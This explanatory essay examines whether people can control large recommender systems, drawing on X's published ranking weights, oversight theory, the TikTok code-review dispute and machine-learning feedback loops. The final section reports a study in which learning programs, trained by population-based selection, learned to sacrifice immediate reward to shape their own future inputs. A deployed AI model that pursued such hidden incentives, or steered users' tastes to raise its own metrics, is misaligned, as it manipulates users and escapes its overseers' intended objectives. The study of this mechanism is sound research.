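# Human control of complex recommender systems and the idea of re-humanising technology

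## How a large recommender chooses what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or articles for each user. Recommenders fill the main feeds of social media services, the home pages of video sites and parts of many news apps. Services adopted them because a large platform holds far more material than anyone could look through. Advertising also pays for many of these services, and people who stay longer see more of it, so services have come to favour items that a user will probably click, like, answer or watch. All such recorded behaviour is usually called engagement.

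The debate over human control of recommender systems is about how far people can direct what these systems show. When a user opens the app, software assembles a feed that no editor has seen. It chooses items partly by using a statistical model that engineers trained on past behaviour and did not write line by line. Some critics hold that people have therefore lost control of what they read and watch. They call for re-humanising technology, which can mean restoring people's visible part in technical systems or making those systems serve human ends. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which parts of a recommender people still set.

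X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example. On January 20, 2026, the company published code for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. Its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to repeat the release every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). X updated the code in May, and on August 13 it added the numbers its live ranking uses, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). No other major social network has opened parts of its recommender in this way, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). However, the researchers in that article doubt that the January code explains much about the feed in practice.

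### One request, step by step

In the documentation for its May code, X (2026) describes the path of a request. First, a program named Home Mixer fetches the list of accounts the user follows and a record of what the user recently liked, replied to, shared or otherwise acted on. Later stages draw mainly on this record of actions.

Next the system gathers candidates, the posts that might appear. A store named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. Posts from the rest of the platform come through Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, which uses two neural networks to pick a small number of promising posts out of millions. One network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length, p. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products (u ·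 p = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …). A high total means the post resembles what this user tends to engage with, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates.

Filters shrink the pool by removing duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen and posts behind a subscription the user lacks. They also remove posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted. The filters apply yes-or-no rules and don't use predictions.

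The second half of Phoenix then estimates what the user would do with each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and X's engineers adapted it from the language model Grok-1. It takes in the user's history and the candidate posts, and outputs a set of probabilities for each post: that the user will like it, reply, repost it, watch the video, follow the author, tap "not interested", mute, block or report. The engineers designed the network so that a post's probabilities don't depend on the other posts in the batch, which lets X store and reuse scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, a user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed built from stored scores.

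The system then combines the probabilities in a weighted sum to produce a ranking score, which largely determines a post's place. Multipliers lower the score of posts whose author already appears in the feed and adjust the score of posts from strangers. The system sorts the posts and keeps the top ones, and a last round of filters removes deleted posts, spam, violence, gore and surplus branches of the same conversation. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that in August a few thousand candidates came in, 50 remained after scoring and 35 reached the screen. The 15 extra posts allow the last filters to remove some without leaving gaps in the feed. The advertising software can then change the order again by moving ordinary posts so that advertisements sit next to suitable material.

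### The ranking score

The formula in X's documentation takes one line:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take this action on this post, and the sum runs over every action the model predicts. Actions that X treats as welcome, such as likes and reposts, have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

What people see depends heavily on the weights. In an invented example, the system predicts only three actions and gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50.

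| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.34 | −0.11 |

Post B is more contentious than Post A. It is less likely to be liked, but five times as likely to get a reply and four times as likely to be reported. With the first set of weights, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.34, so B goes on top. If an engineer cuts the reply weight from 10 to 1, A drops to 0.06 and B to −0.11, so A goes on top, even though the model's estimates haven't changed. On a live service, the same edit would affect every user's feed at once.

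X's real weights became public in August 2026. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) reproduces the list, in which an ordinary reply or a quote had a weight of 5 and a repost had a weight of 1. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a private individual who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
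|---|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Many people misread these numbers at first. Social Media Today, for instance, listed some of them as points per action, and a claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct this, Antipov reports. The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities and have nothing to do with a count of past likes or reports. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would hardly affect the score at all. (The invented example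 above has far too many reports to be realistic.)

The weights are even harder to interpret because, according to a comment in the code that Foreground Digital points to, they reflect both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. The weight for copying a link is forty times the weight for a like, but X does not necessarily value a copied link forty times as much. A single weight also means little without the others. The "not interested" penalty grew by more than a quarter between August and December, but the like weight grew faster, so a predicted "not interested" went from offsetting about 86 predicted likes to offsetting about 79. The penalty did grow relative to the weight for a copied link, which did not change.

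The adjustments after the sum can also change the order. In the August settings, an author's first post in a batch keeps its full score, and the nth post keeps a share equal to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, or 62.5% for the second and about 44% for the third. If the author of post B, which won with a score of 0.34, already has two posts higher up, B's score falls to just under 0.149 and post A, at 0.15, ranks above it. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the same reduction applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts. Another step penalises posts that are too similar, and a single setting, 0.65 in August, determines how far variety can override the score.

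### Where people already decide

The transformer supplies the probabilities, but people choose nearly everything around it, beginning with the list of actions to predict. X's documentation names fifteen. *X Algorithm Scoring* from skills.sh counts 18 in the scoring function, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in August, and Mick counts 31 scores in December. These totals evidently do not all cover the same things. An outcome missing from the list cannot enter the sum. None of the fifteen actions represents learning something or being glad afterwards of the time spent. Engagement serves as a measurable proxy for what people care about, but Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which the two diverged on X.

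People also set the weights, and they can change them quickly. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, every weight in Twitter's 2023 code was a setting that staff could move anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 without deploying new software. In July 2026, X wanted people to see more posts from their mutual follows, the accounts they follow that also follow them back, as *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported. Its engineers added a bonus of 15 to the normal reply weight of 5, but only for original posts by mutual follows. The bonus is multiplied by the model's predicted chance of a reply, so a post gains 0.15 if that chance is 1% and 1.5 if it is 10%. A friend's announcement that is very unlikely to get a reply therefore gains almost nothing, even though X presented the change as a boost for friends.

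Filters remove a post regardless of its score. The August code contains a long list of safety labels that keep a post out of the home feed, including spam, malicious links, violent speech, impersonation and one for emergency use only. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X applies to posts from strangers but not to posts from followed accounts. Some of these checks rely on classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this produces more false alarms. That is easier to defend for a stranger's post than for one the user asked to receive. Legislation also affects the filters. One of them withholds certain posts from recommendation during Brazil's 2026 elections, and the programmers quoted the statute in a comment above the rule.

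Engineers also choose which user behaviour goes into the training data. This choice matters more than it would in most software because of a feedback loop in which recommendations change what people do, and what people do trains later recommendations. Antipov gives an example from X's notes, where a mute or report affects ranking only if the user saw the post in the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should not have the usual effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more careful and leaves open whether coordinated reports could still have an effect through training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

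Finally, a change must pass tests. Large services commonly try a new setting on a random group of users, compare that group with everyone else, and keep the setting if a chosen measure improves. Someone has to choose the measure and decide how much improvement is enough. X's code supports such trials. It can sort each pairing of post and viewer into one of a hundred fixed groups and withhold some of them, and parts of the boost for new authors differ between experimental groups. Since August, outsiders may also propose changes, though X decides whether to accept them. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, an X executive said that the company's engineers would consider code submitted by the public.

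### Hand-written features and hand-written rules

X states in its documentation for the 2026 system that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a fact about a post, author or user that engineers define in advance and feed to the model. Twitter's 2023 release contained hundreds of them, according to the newsletter helloai. It also contained labels such as "author_is_republican", which caused a stir, although the code did not show how the company used them (Fortune, 2023). The 2026 system's transformer learns its own distinctions from the sequence of a user's past actions, so engineers no longer maintain a list of features they could read and edit.

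The claim concerns the inputs to the prediction, not the objective, which has changed much less since 2023. The older system also multiplied predicted probabilities by weights, and negative feedback already counted heavily, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out at the time. CSMaP, a New York University centre for research on social media and politics, passed on the 2023 ratios: a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. In August 2026 a like was again worth half a repost, but a reply was worth only five reposts.

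Many hand-written rules also remain, including the repeated-author formula, the 75% factor for strangers, the safety labels and the requirement that a video last at least ten seconds before a predicted view can add to its score. The weights are constants in a settings file. Antipov reports a cutoff that removes posts older than 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds different age limits for different sources of candidates and calls the single figure too broad. SimClusters, which helloai lists as part of the 2023 system, is also in the August code, where it helps find posts by strangers.

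Later releases have kept the same design. The May update added a small working model that anyone can run, software to classify content, and the code that places advertisements. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that it followed the same sequence, from retrieval to the ranking model to the weighted sum. The August release added the real weights, the visibility rules and the training code. It also included a different scoring method, which rates each post against the average of its batch, but X had left it switched off.

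Most of the changes since then have been to settings. The "not interested" penalty went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each rise was exactly ten per cent, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a value fitted to data. The boost that shows new posts to strangers applied in August to authors with fewer than 1,000 followers, and by December to those with fewer than 50,000. X has also added new rules, starting on November 19 with labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. By early December, its software was looking up those labels for the top 200 candidates while it built a feed. According to X, a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for its predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force, but the public code doesn't include the last switch that would confirm it.

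## What full human control would mean

X's staff choose the feed's weights, filters, training data and tests. Whether that counts as control depends on what "control" means, and people who argue about recommenders use the word in at least four ways: approving every output, predicting outputs, setting the system's aims and limits, or detecting and correcting bad results. Full human control, taken literally, would require all four.

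Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce its risks only if they meet four conditions. These are causal power (the ability to make a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose a course, stay attentive and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do what the role requires). How much knowledge and power the person needs depends on the kind of control.

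| Kind of control | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | What each output is and whom it will reach | Stop it before it takes effect |
| Predicting outputs | The inputs and how the system responds to them | Work out the response in advance |
| Setting aims and limits | Which results matter and which settings produce them | Change those settings |
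| Detecting and correcting bad results | What has happened and whether it was bad | Undo it or prevent a repeat |

### Approving every output

A householder could give approval each time the boiler fires, but that would defeat the purpose of a thermostat. Newspaper editors routinely approve everything on the front page. Every reader gets the same page, so an editor who spends an hour on it has checked what the whole readership will see.

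A video feed differs from viewer to viewer, so the number of decisions grows with the audience. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has one billion users and each sees 200 recommended items a day. A reviewer who made one decision a second for eight hours without a break could review 28,800 items.

1,000,000,000 users × 200 items = 200,000,000,000 choices a day

200,000,000,000 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 6.9 million reviewers

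The service would need about seven million reviewers on duty every day, or nearly ten million if each of them works a five-day week. The inputs are invented, but the total is realistic. In YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026), the company put Shorts, its short videos, at an average of 200 billion views a day. (Some of those viewers will have searched for a video or followed a link, so not every view is a recommendation.)

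One second is also far too short for a judgement. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) cites an average of 12 seconds for an EU border guard to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. At that pace, the service would need about 83 million reviewers. Reviewing each upload once would take far fewer people, but they would decide only whether a video may circulate, and software would still choose who sees it.

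Even an unlimited staff would miss some harms if they judged items one at a time. A reviewer might reasonably approve each of fifty videos about dieting, but a teenager could be harmed by seeing all fifty in one evening. To catch that, the reviewer would have to read the user's viewing history before every decision.

### Reviewers who only sign off

Wagner is mainly concerned with people who already hold such jobs. He calls a process "quasi-automation" when software in effect makes the decisions and a human rubber-stamps them.

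One of Wagner's cases is Facebook's outsourced content moderation in the 2010s. Moderators had a few seconds for each item, and some in the Philippines handled thousands of items a day for a few dollars an hour. Software chose what they saw, partly by counting complaints, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook kept people in the process partly to suggest that humans were in charge. He infers this from how the system worked, and he allows that the moderators did some things machines could not yet do. Police officers who search air passengers on a computer's recommendation are in a similar position. In theory they may ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, and they are personally liable for mistakes.

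He lists seven signs of quasi-automation: the person has little time, has few qualifications, bears heavy legal liability, gets poor support, has to adapt to the machine, lacks relevant information, or rarely overrules the result. The seven million reviewers would show most of these signs. But a reviewer who rarely overrules a very accurate system may be doing the job well, so the rate of disagreement means little unless someone also counts the errors the reviewer let through.

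The distinction matters in law because certain safeguards in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to fully automated decisions. A company could try to avoid them by adding a person with no real say. European data protection authorities have responded that a "token gesture" does not count as human intervention.

Rubber-stamping isn't inevitable. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed. People often accept automated advice without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias, but operators have also caught machine errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make overseers more motivated to do the job properly. Another approach is to give people only the doubtful cases. Software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains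 only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when choosing from such a set.

A video service could similarly send one recommendation in 100,000 to human reviewers. At 30 seconds each, checking that share of the 200 billion daily recommendations would occupy about 2,100 people. A large company could afford to employ them, but they would no longer be approving every output, and software would decide which cases they saw.

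### Predicting outputs

Anyone can predict that a thermostat will turn the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature. A newspaper editor knows what the front page will look like before readers see it. The only practical way for an engineer to predict one person's video feed is to run the recommender, because the feed depends on that person's history, the thousands of candidate videos available at that moment and a model whose learned numbers can't be read as rules.

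Engineers can still predict averages. They may learn from a trial that giving replies more weight will raise the number of replies by a certain percentage, even though they have no idea what any given user will see. Such predictions are enough for many purposes. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. Being able to predict something also does not by itself give people power over it, as with the weather.

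### Setting aims and limits

The owner of a thermostat sets a temperature and the device maintains it. A newspaper's owner and editor can set a policy on graphic photographs that the staff apply every night. On a video feed, people choose what raises a video's score and what the filters exclude. This kind of control works only if the settings have an effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button.

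Whether a few settings can govern so many outputs is an old question in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the best-known answer in the 1950s with his law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. Suppose 12 different disturbances can hit a system, the controller has 4 responses, and the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most 4 disturbances, one for each response, so there must be at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes. To hold the system at a single outcome, the controller needs 12 responses.

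Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of outcomes, disturbances and responses, measured on a logarithmic scale so that division becomes subtraction. K is the variety that buffering removes without any action by the controller, just as thick walls keep out some of the cold.

Control by category seems to let a human team with a few hundred settings control a feed with billions of pairings of video and viewer, which the law at first appears to rule out. A rule that removes spam applies one response to a million different posts and gets the same acceptable outcome each time, so the assumption that one response leads to different outcomes no longer holds. A thermostat works in a similar way. Sunshine, guests and an open window all change the temperature, and the thermostat has to respond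 only to that change. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, moving at random either faster or more slowly.

Control by category avoids the requirement of Ashby's law only to the extent that differences within a category don't matter. If a news report and a tribute to a killer use the same violent clip, a filter that recognises only the clip will keep both or remove both. To treat them differently, people have to add a category and a way to recognise it. Software must do the recognising because no staff could, so most of the variety the law requires comes from the machine, and people depend on how well it sorts.

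They also depend on choosing the right categories. YouTube wants to reduce the spread of low-quality AI videos, but notes in its letter that videos of people playing games and ASMR (soft sounds that many listeners find relaxing) once seemed odd and are now mainstream. A broad early rule against pointless videos might have removed both.

### Detecting and correcting bad results

Human control requires someone to notice a problem and correct it, as when a person in a cold room turns up the heat. When a newspaper makes a mistake, many readers see it and some write in, so the paper prints a correction, though it can't recall the copies it has sold. A video service can remove a bad video from every future feed, but problems are harder to detect because no two viewers see quite the same feed and a viewer can't easily tell whether a strange run of videos is a fault. Mozilla, the organisation behind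 the Firefox browser, describes large recommenders as running with "little and mostly reactive human intervention".

The people who make corrections also have limited capacity. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a signal. Human reviewers are one such channel. At 30 seconds an item, 3,000 of them can review about 2.9 million items a day out of the 200 billion. They achieve more by finding the setting that caused an error and having it changed, which can prevent many repeats.

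### Meaningful human control

Because nobody can approve or predict every item, some philosophers and engineers have proposed a weaker standard, meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that people who agree on the need for human control often disagree about what makes it meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical account that they hoped designers could use. They think it is not enough for a human to be part of the process, since that person may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

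The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie in between. If those reasons or the facts had been different, the system's behaviour must have differed accordingly. For example, a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs fails this condition. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

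A feed that ranks by predicted engagement can go wrong in the same way. X's boost for mutual follows uses a predicted reply as a proxy for friendship, roughly as the image classifier used snow as a proxy for wolves. The boost can therefore miss a friend's announcement that needs no reply, just as the classifier could miss a wolf photographed on grass. Other parts of X's system meet the condition better. The system removes posts by blocked authors whatever their score, and its filter for Brazil's elections applies what legislators decided.

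Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect tracking by systems that work with probabilities, and they suggest setting a reliability threshold to suit the purpose. They also accept simplifying the surroundings instead of improving the machine, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes. A separate app for children, such as YouTube Kids, applies a similar idea to video.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. In the paper's military example, the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody meets both parts of the condition,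 which leaves a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes such gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

A company that runs a feed could easily have the same gap. Its engineers may know that weighting replies heavily promotes quarrels, but think setting the aim is management's job. Its managers may answer for the product in public while believing that the formula simply shows people what they like.

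Tracing does not require that anyone intended the bad result. This matters for feeds, since Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that in many cases of algorithmic curation one cannot identify an intention to manipulate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare tracing to how we judge a drunk driver, who may have been unable to control the car when it crashed but is responsible for choosing to drink. A manager who approves a new weight after a trial has shown that it spreads abuse is in much the same position.

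Software can help with part of the tracing. *FunnelAudit* (2026) presents a method for finding which control inside a recommender was decisive when several routes supply candidates. The simplest test changes one control and checks whether the outcome changes. But if two routes both supplied a video, switching off either one makes no difference, so the test finds neither responsible. The method therefore also changes other controls first and checks whether the audited control then becomes decisive. This identifies a component, but the company still needs a record of who chose its setting and why.

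### Whose control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, provided they are human reasons. If only the owner's reasons count, a feed that sells as much advertising as possible might meet both conditions and still be bad for everyone else. The two philosophers accept this kind of result because they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They add that deciding which reasons are relevant requires a moral judgement, and that people may disagree about it.

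At least five groups have a claim to control a recommender system. Users can block, mute and press "not interested". Engineers set the weights, owners decide what the engineers should aim for, editors choose items on services that employ them, and the public acts through legislation. For driverless cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the public authority's traffic rules should prevail over a driver's own interpretation of them. Feeds have no comparably complete set of rules, so owners settle most of what the law leaves open. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of personal filters against hate speech on Instagram, argues that commercial pressures lead platforms to put advertisers' risks ahead of harm to users, and that filters users set for themselves could shift some power back to them.

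More control for one person can mean less for another. In January 2026 YouTube announced that parents would soon be able to limit how long their teenagers scroll through Shorts, and could set the limit to zero. A parent who sets it to zero takes away the teenager's choice to scroll through Shorts at all. Many people would accept that for a thirteen-year-old and object to it for a seventeen-year-old, but a general call for human control doesn't settle either case, because both the parent and the teenager are human.

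Giving users more control can also conflict with other aims. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that users may make choices that harm themselves or others, and that a recommender also has to be useful to its operator. It also distinguishes feeling in control from having control. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this difference with a planned experiment using five versions of a news site, two of which let readers set the share of stories that AI recommends. All five versions end with the same 12 headlines, whatever the reader chooses, because the researchers want to measure how the process affects people's perceptions. That suits the experiment, but on a live service the same control would be a pseudo-option.

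## Whether complexity rules out full control

The argument that complexity rules out full control has four premises. The software is too big for anyone to read. Its parts depend on one another so closely that nobody can change just one of them. It learns from data what to favour, so its preferences aren't written down as rules that people can read. Finally, it changes the people whose behaviour it learns from. There is evidence for each premise, but the premises count against different kinds of control.

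### Size

The best-known figure for the size of such a system comes from a lawsuit over TikTok. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app's American business or see the app banned. ByteDance sued, and the U.S. government (2024) argued that nobody could adequately check TikTok's software. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, told the court that ByteDance had put the source code at 2 billion lines in 2022. He gave figures of about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. ByteDance had proposed a security agreement under which the American company Oracle would inspect the code. According to Newman, Oracle estimated that this would take three years even if the code did not change, and ByteDance updates it regularly.

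Reading all 2 billion lines of code would take one careful reviewer roughly 2,500 years, assuming 400 lines an hour and 2,000 hours a year. About 830 reviewers could finish in three years, but by then much of what they had read would be out of date.

Christopher Simkins, an expert witness for TikTok who had represented the Justice Department on the committee that screens foreign investment, thought the comparison was misleading. The 2 billion lines covered the whole platform, including everything on its servers, whereas Windows and Zoom are single applications. TikTok's iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. Simkins also pointed out that press reports had put Google's code at 2 billion lines nearly ten years earlier.

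The iPhone app does not rank videos, so his figure does not show how much code a reviewer of the recommender would have to read. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues at Google (2015) estimate that machine learning may make up at most 5% of the code in a mature system, and that the rest mainly moves data around and connects components. Even 5% of 2 billion lines would be 100 million, twice the size of Windows. But the decisions that people most want to control can take up far less code. On X, the scoring formula takes one line and its weights are constants in a settings file.

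Reviewers also don't have to read everything. Oracle's estimate of three years was for the line-by-line check that Newman was discussing. In the draft agreement, Oracle had committed to finishing a first review within 180 days, and Simkins described a mixture of automated scans, comparisons between borrowed open-source code and the public originals, and human reading of selected parts. ByteDance would have supplied an inventory of the software's modules. After the first review, inspectors would have compared each update with the version they had already approved and run the finished program in a secure environment to see how it behaved. Both estimates predate AI tools that can work through very large bodies of code, so reading speed is now a weaker objection.

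Newman had a better objection, which would hold even if someone checked every line of code. TikTok's staff can manually boost a video, a practice the company calls "heating", and viewers can't tell when they have. The code for heating is the same whether an employee uses it to promote a singer or a foreign government's propaganda. The feed also provides little evidence of why a video was shown. During a war, a video attacking an American ally might appear because it was popular, because TikTok's curators thought it newsworthy, or because Beijing wanted people to see it.

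Simkins replied that every heating campaign has an identification number and would need approval from TikTok's American subsidiary, and that Oracle and an independent monitor would compare the records with written policies. This would check people's decisions only if the records were complete, and the government did not trust ByteDance enough to rely on them.

### The 2026 arrangement for TikTok

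The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a year later ByteDance transferred the American service to a joint venture called TikTok USDS. Fortune (2026) reported that the result looks a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years before. According to the announcement on the website of Silver Lake, an investment firm and part owner, the venture will retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Oracle will host the algorithm in its cloud and help the venture review source code, while also owning part of the venture. Oracle, Silver Lake and a third investor, MGX, hold 45% of the shares between them, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%.

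ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to the venture. In May 2026 the Democratic senator Edward Markey wrote to the venture's president to ask what that means in practice. Markey (2026) wanted to know whether ByteDance had handed over a copy once or would go on supervising the code, whether anyone had finished the first review, and whether retraining would cover the core recommender or only portions of it. He also described a dilemma. If ByteDance supplied an urgent security fix with a harmful change hidden inside it, the venture would have to choose between protecting users at once and taking the time to inspect the fix properly. (Markey's letter applies the figure of 2 billion lines to TikTok's algorithms, although Newman had used it for the whole platform.)

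On the same day, Markey (2026) asked Oracle whether its own employees would read code or only confirm that the venture had read it. He complained that Oracle had refused repeated requests to brief his staff.

The executive branch was satisfied with less. In July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that a ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. One reason was that the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm, information the office took from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. The White House budget director lifted the ban in August in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

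Retraining would give the venture's staff real influence over what the model learns. But American users' past behaviour is partly a response to what the old algorithm showed them, so a model trained on those records can reproduce some of that algorithm's tendencies, even if every engineer involved is independent of ByteDance.

### Entanglement

In ordinary software, an engineer can often change one function and leave the rest alone. Sculley and colleagues argue that this rarely works in machine learning, where "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much to rely on each input given all the others, so if one input changes, training will adjust the importance of the rest.

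A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model estimates a user's interest in cooking from two signals, viewing time and likes. Each signal equals the true interest plus random noise, and the true interest varies from user to user with a variance of 1. The best weight for signal *i*, with noise of variance vᵢ, is

wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) ÷ (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

If viewing time and likes both have noise of variance 1, each gets a weight of 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The company then introduces autoplay, and videos keep playing while people are out of the room. Viewing time becomes a less reliable sign of interest, and the variance of its noise rises to 4. After retraining, its weight falls to 0.25 ÷ 2.25, or 0.11, while the weight for likes rises to 1 ÷ 2.25, or 0.44. Likes now count for a third more, although the company changed nothing about them. A real model has far more inputs, and its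 designers can't work out the adjustments with a formula.

Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to the choice of training examples, the settings of the learning process and almost anything else an engineer might adjust. They also warn that other programs may use a model's predictions without its engineers' knowledge. If a notification system relies on the feed's predictions in this way, an improvement to the feed could change which alerts people receive.

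Engineers respond by measuring effects they can't deduce. They can watch for sudden changes in a model's predictions, or run a trial on a random group of users. This works well for one change at a time, but two changes that each do well in a trial may do badly together. Engineers can't test every combination, since just twenty on-off settings can be combined in 1,048,576 ways.

The problem only partly applies to the weights in X's scoring formula, because they lie outside the model. An engineer can calculate exactly how a new weight would reorder any batch of posts. The weight's effects six months later are much harder to isolate, because by then the feedback loop has begun to change the model's predictions.

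### Learned preferences

X's first code release of 2026 drew criticism on similar grounds. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist in Hamburg, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that it was less transparent than it seemed. In his view, people could find preferences for certain posts in the code of earlier versions. The new model instead learns from likes, replies and reposts, and he argues that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of these through insults, emotional content and disinformation. Elon Musk would then not need to tell programmers to favour such posts, because the model would already have learned that anger holds people's attention.

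The institute also noted that the January release left out the training data and, apparently, the weights for ranking posts. X's later releases included some of this missing material. Wiedemann's main point still holds, because none of them shows what the live model has learned from users' records. However, he inferred the bias from how such a model learns and did not measure it in X's model.

If the live model were published, outsiders would find it hard to read its preferences, because these are spread over a huge number of learned values and no single one means "prefer angry posts". They could still experiment with the model by giving it the same user history and two versions of a post, one polite and one insulting, and seeing which gets the higher score. With thousands of such pairs, they could estimate how much insults raise a post's score without knowing how the model detects them.

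People can also weaken a learned preference they can't locate. Cutting the weight for replies can drop a contentious post below a calmer one, as in the invented example of Posts A and B. The model still predicts that anger will attract replies, but that prediction affects the feed much less. Published weights make X's system easier to steer than one would expect from its learned part, and easier for outsiders to criticise.

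But the same cut also demotes posts that attract helpful replies, such as a widow's question about probate that dozens of people would have answered kindly. To spare her post, X would need to tell hostile replies from helpful ones, which would probably mean adding another model with its own learned tendencies.

### Feedback loops

A recommender can also improve its results by changing the user's tastes, which have so far been treated as fixed. In an invented example, a video service compares two feeds. A user watches a varied feed for 10 minutes a day. A narrow feed, which pushes one kind of video, holds the same user for only 8 minutes a day at first. After ten days, the user has acquired a taste for that kind of video and watches for 13 minutes a day.

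| Length of trial | Minutes watched, varied feed | Minutes watched, narrow feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 8 |
| 14 days | 140 | 132 |
| 28 days | 280 | 314 |

A company will keep the varied feed if it tests for two weeks, but the narrow feed if it tests for four. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting to change users' tastes. Companies have a legitimate reason to prefer the longer test, because judging a feed by its first day tends to reward clickbait.

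Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this mechanism in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future data. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between an action with a higher immediate reward and one that increased its next reward. The researchers designed the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always have chosen the first action. They then added an outer process that trained several copies at once, compared their results over a longer period and replaced the weaker copies with the stronger ones. Under this process, programs could learn to give up immediate reward to improve their own future conditions.

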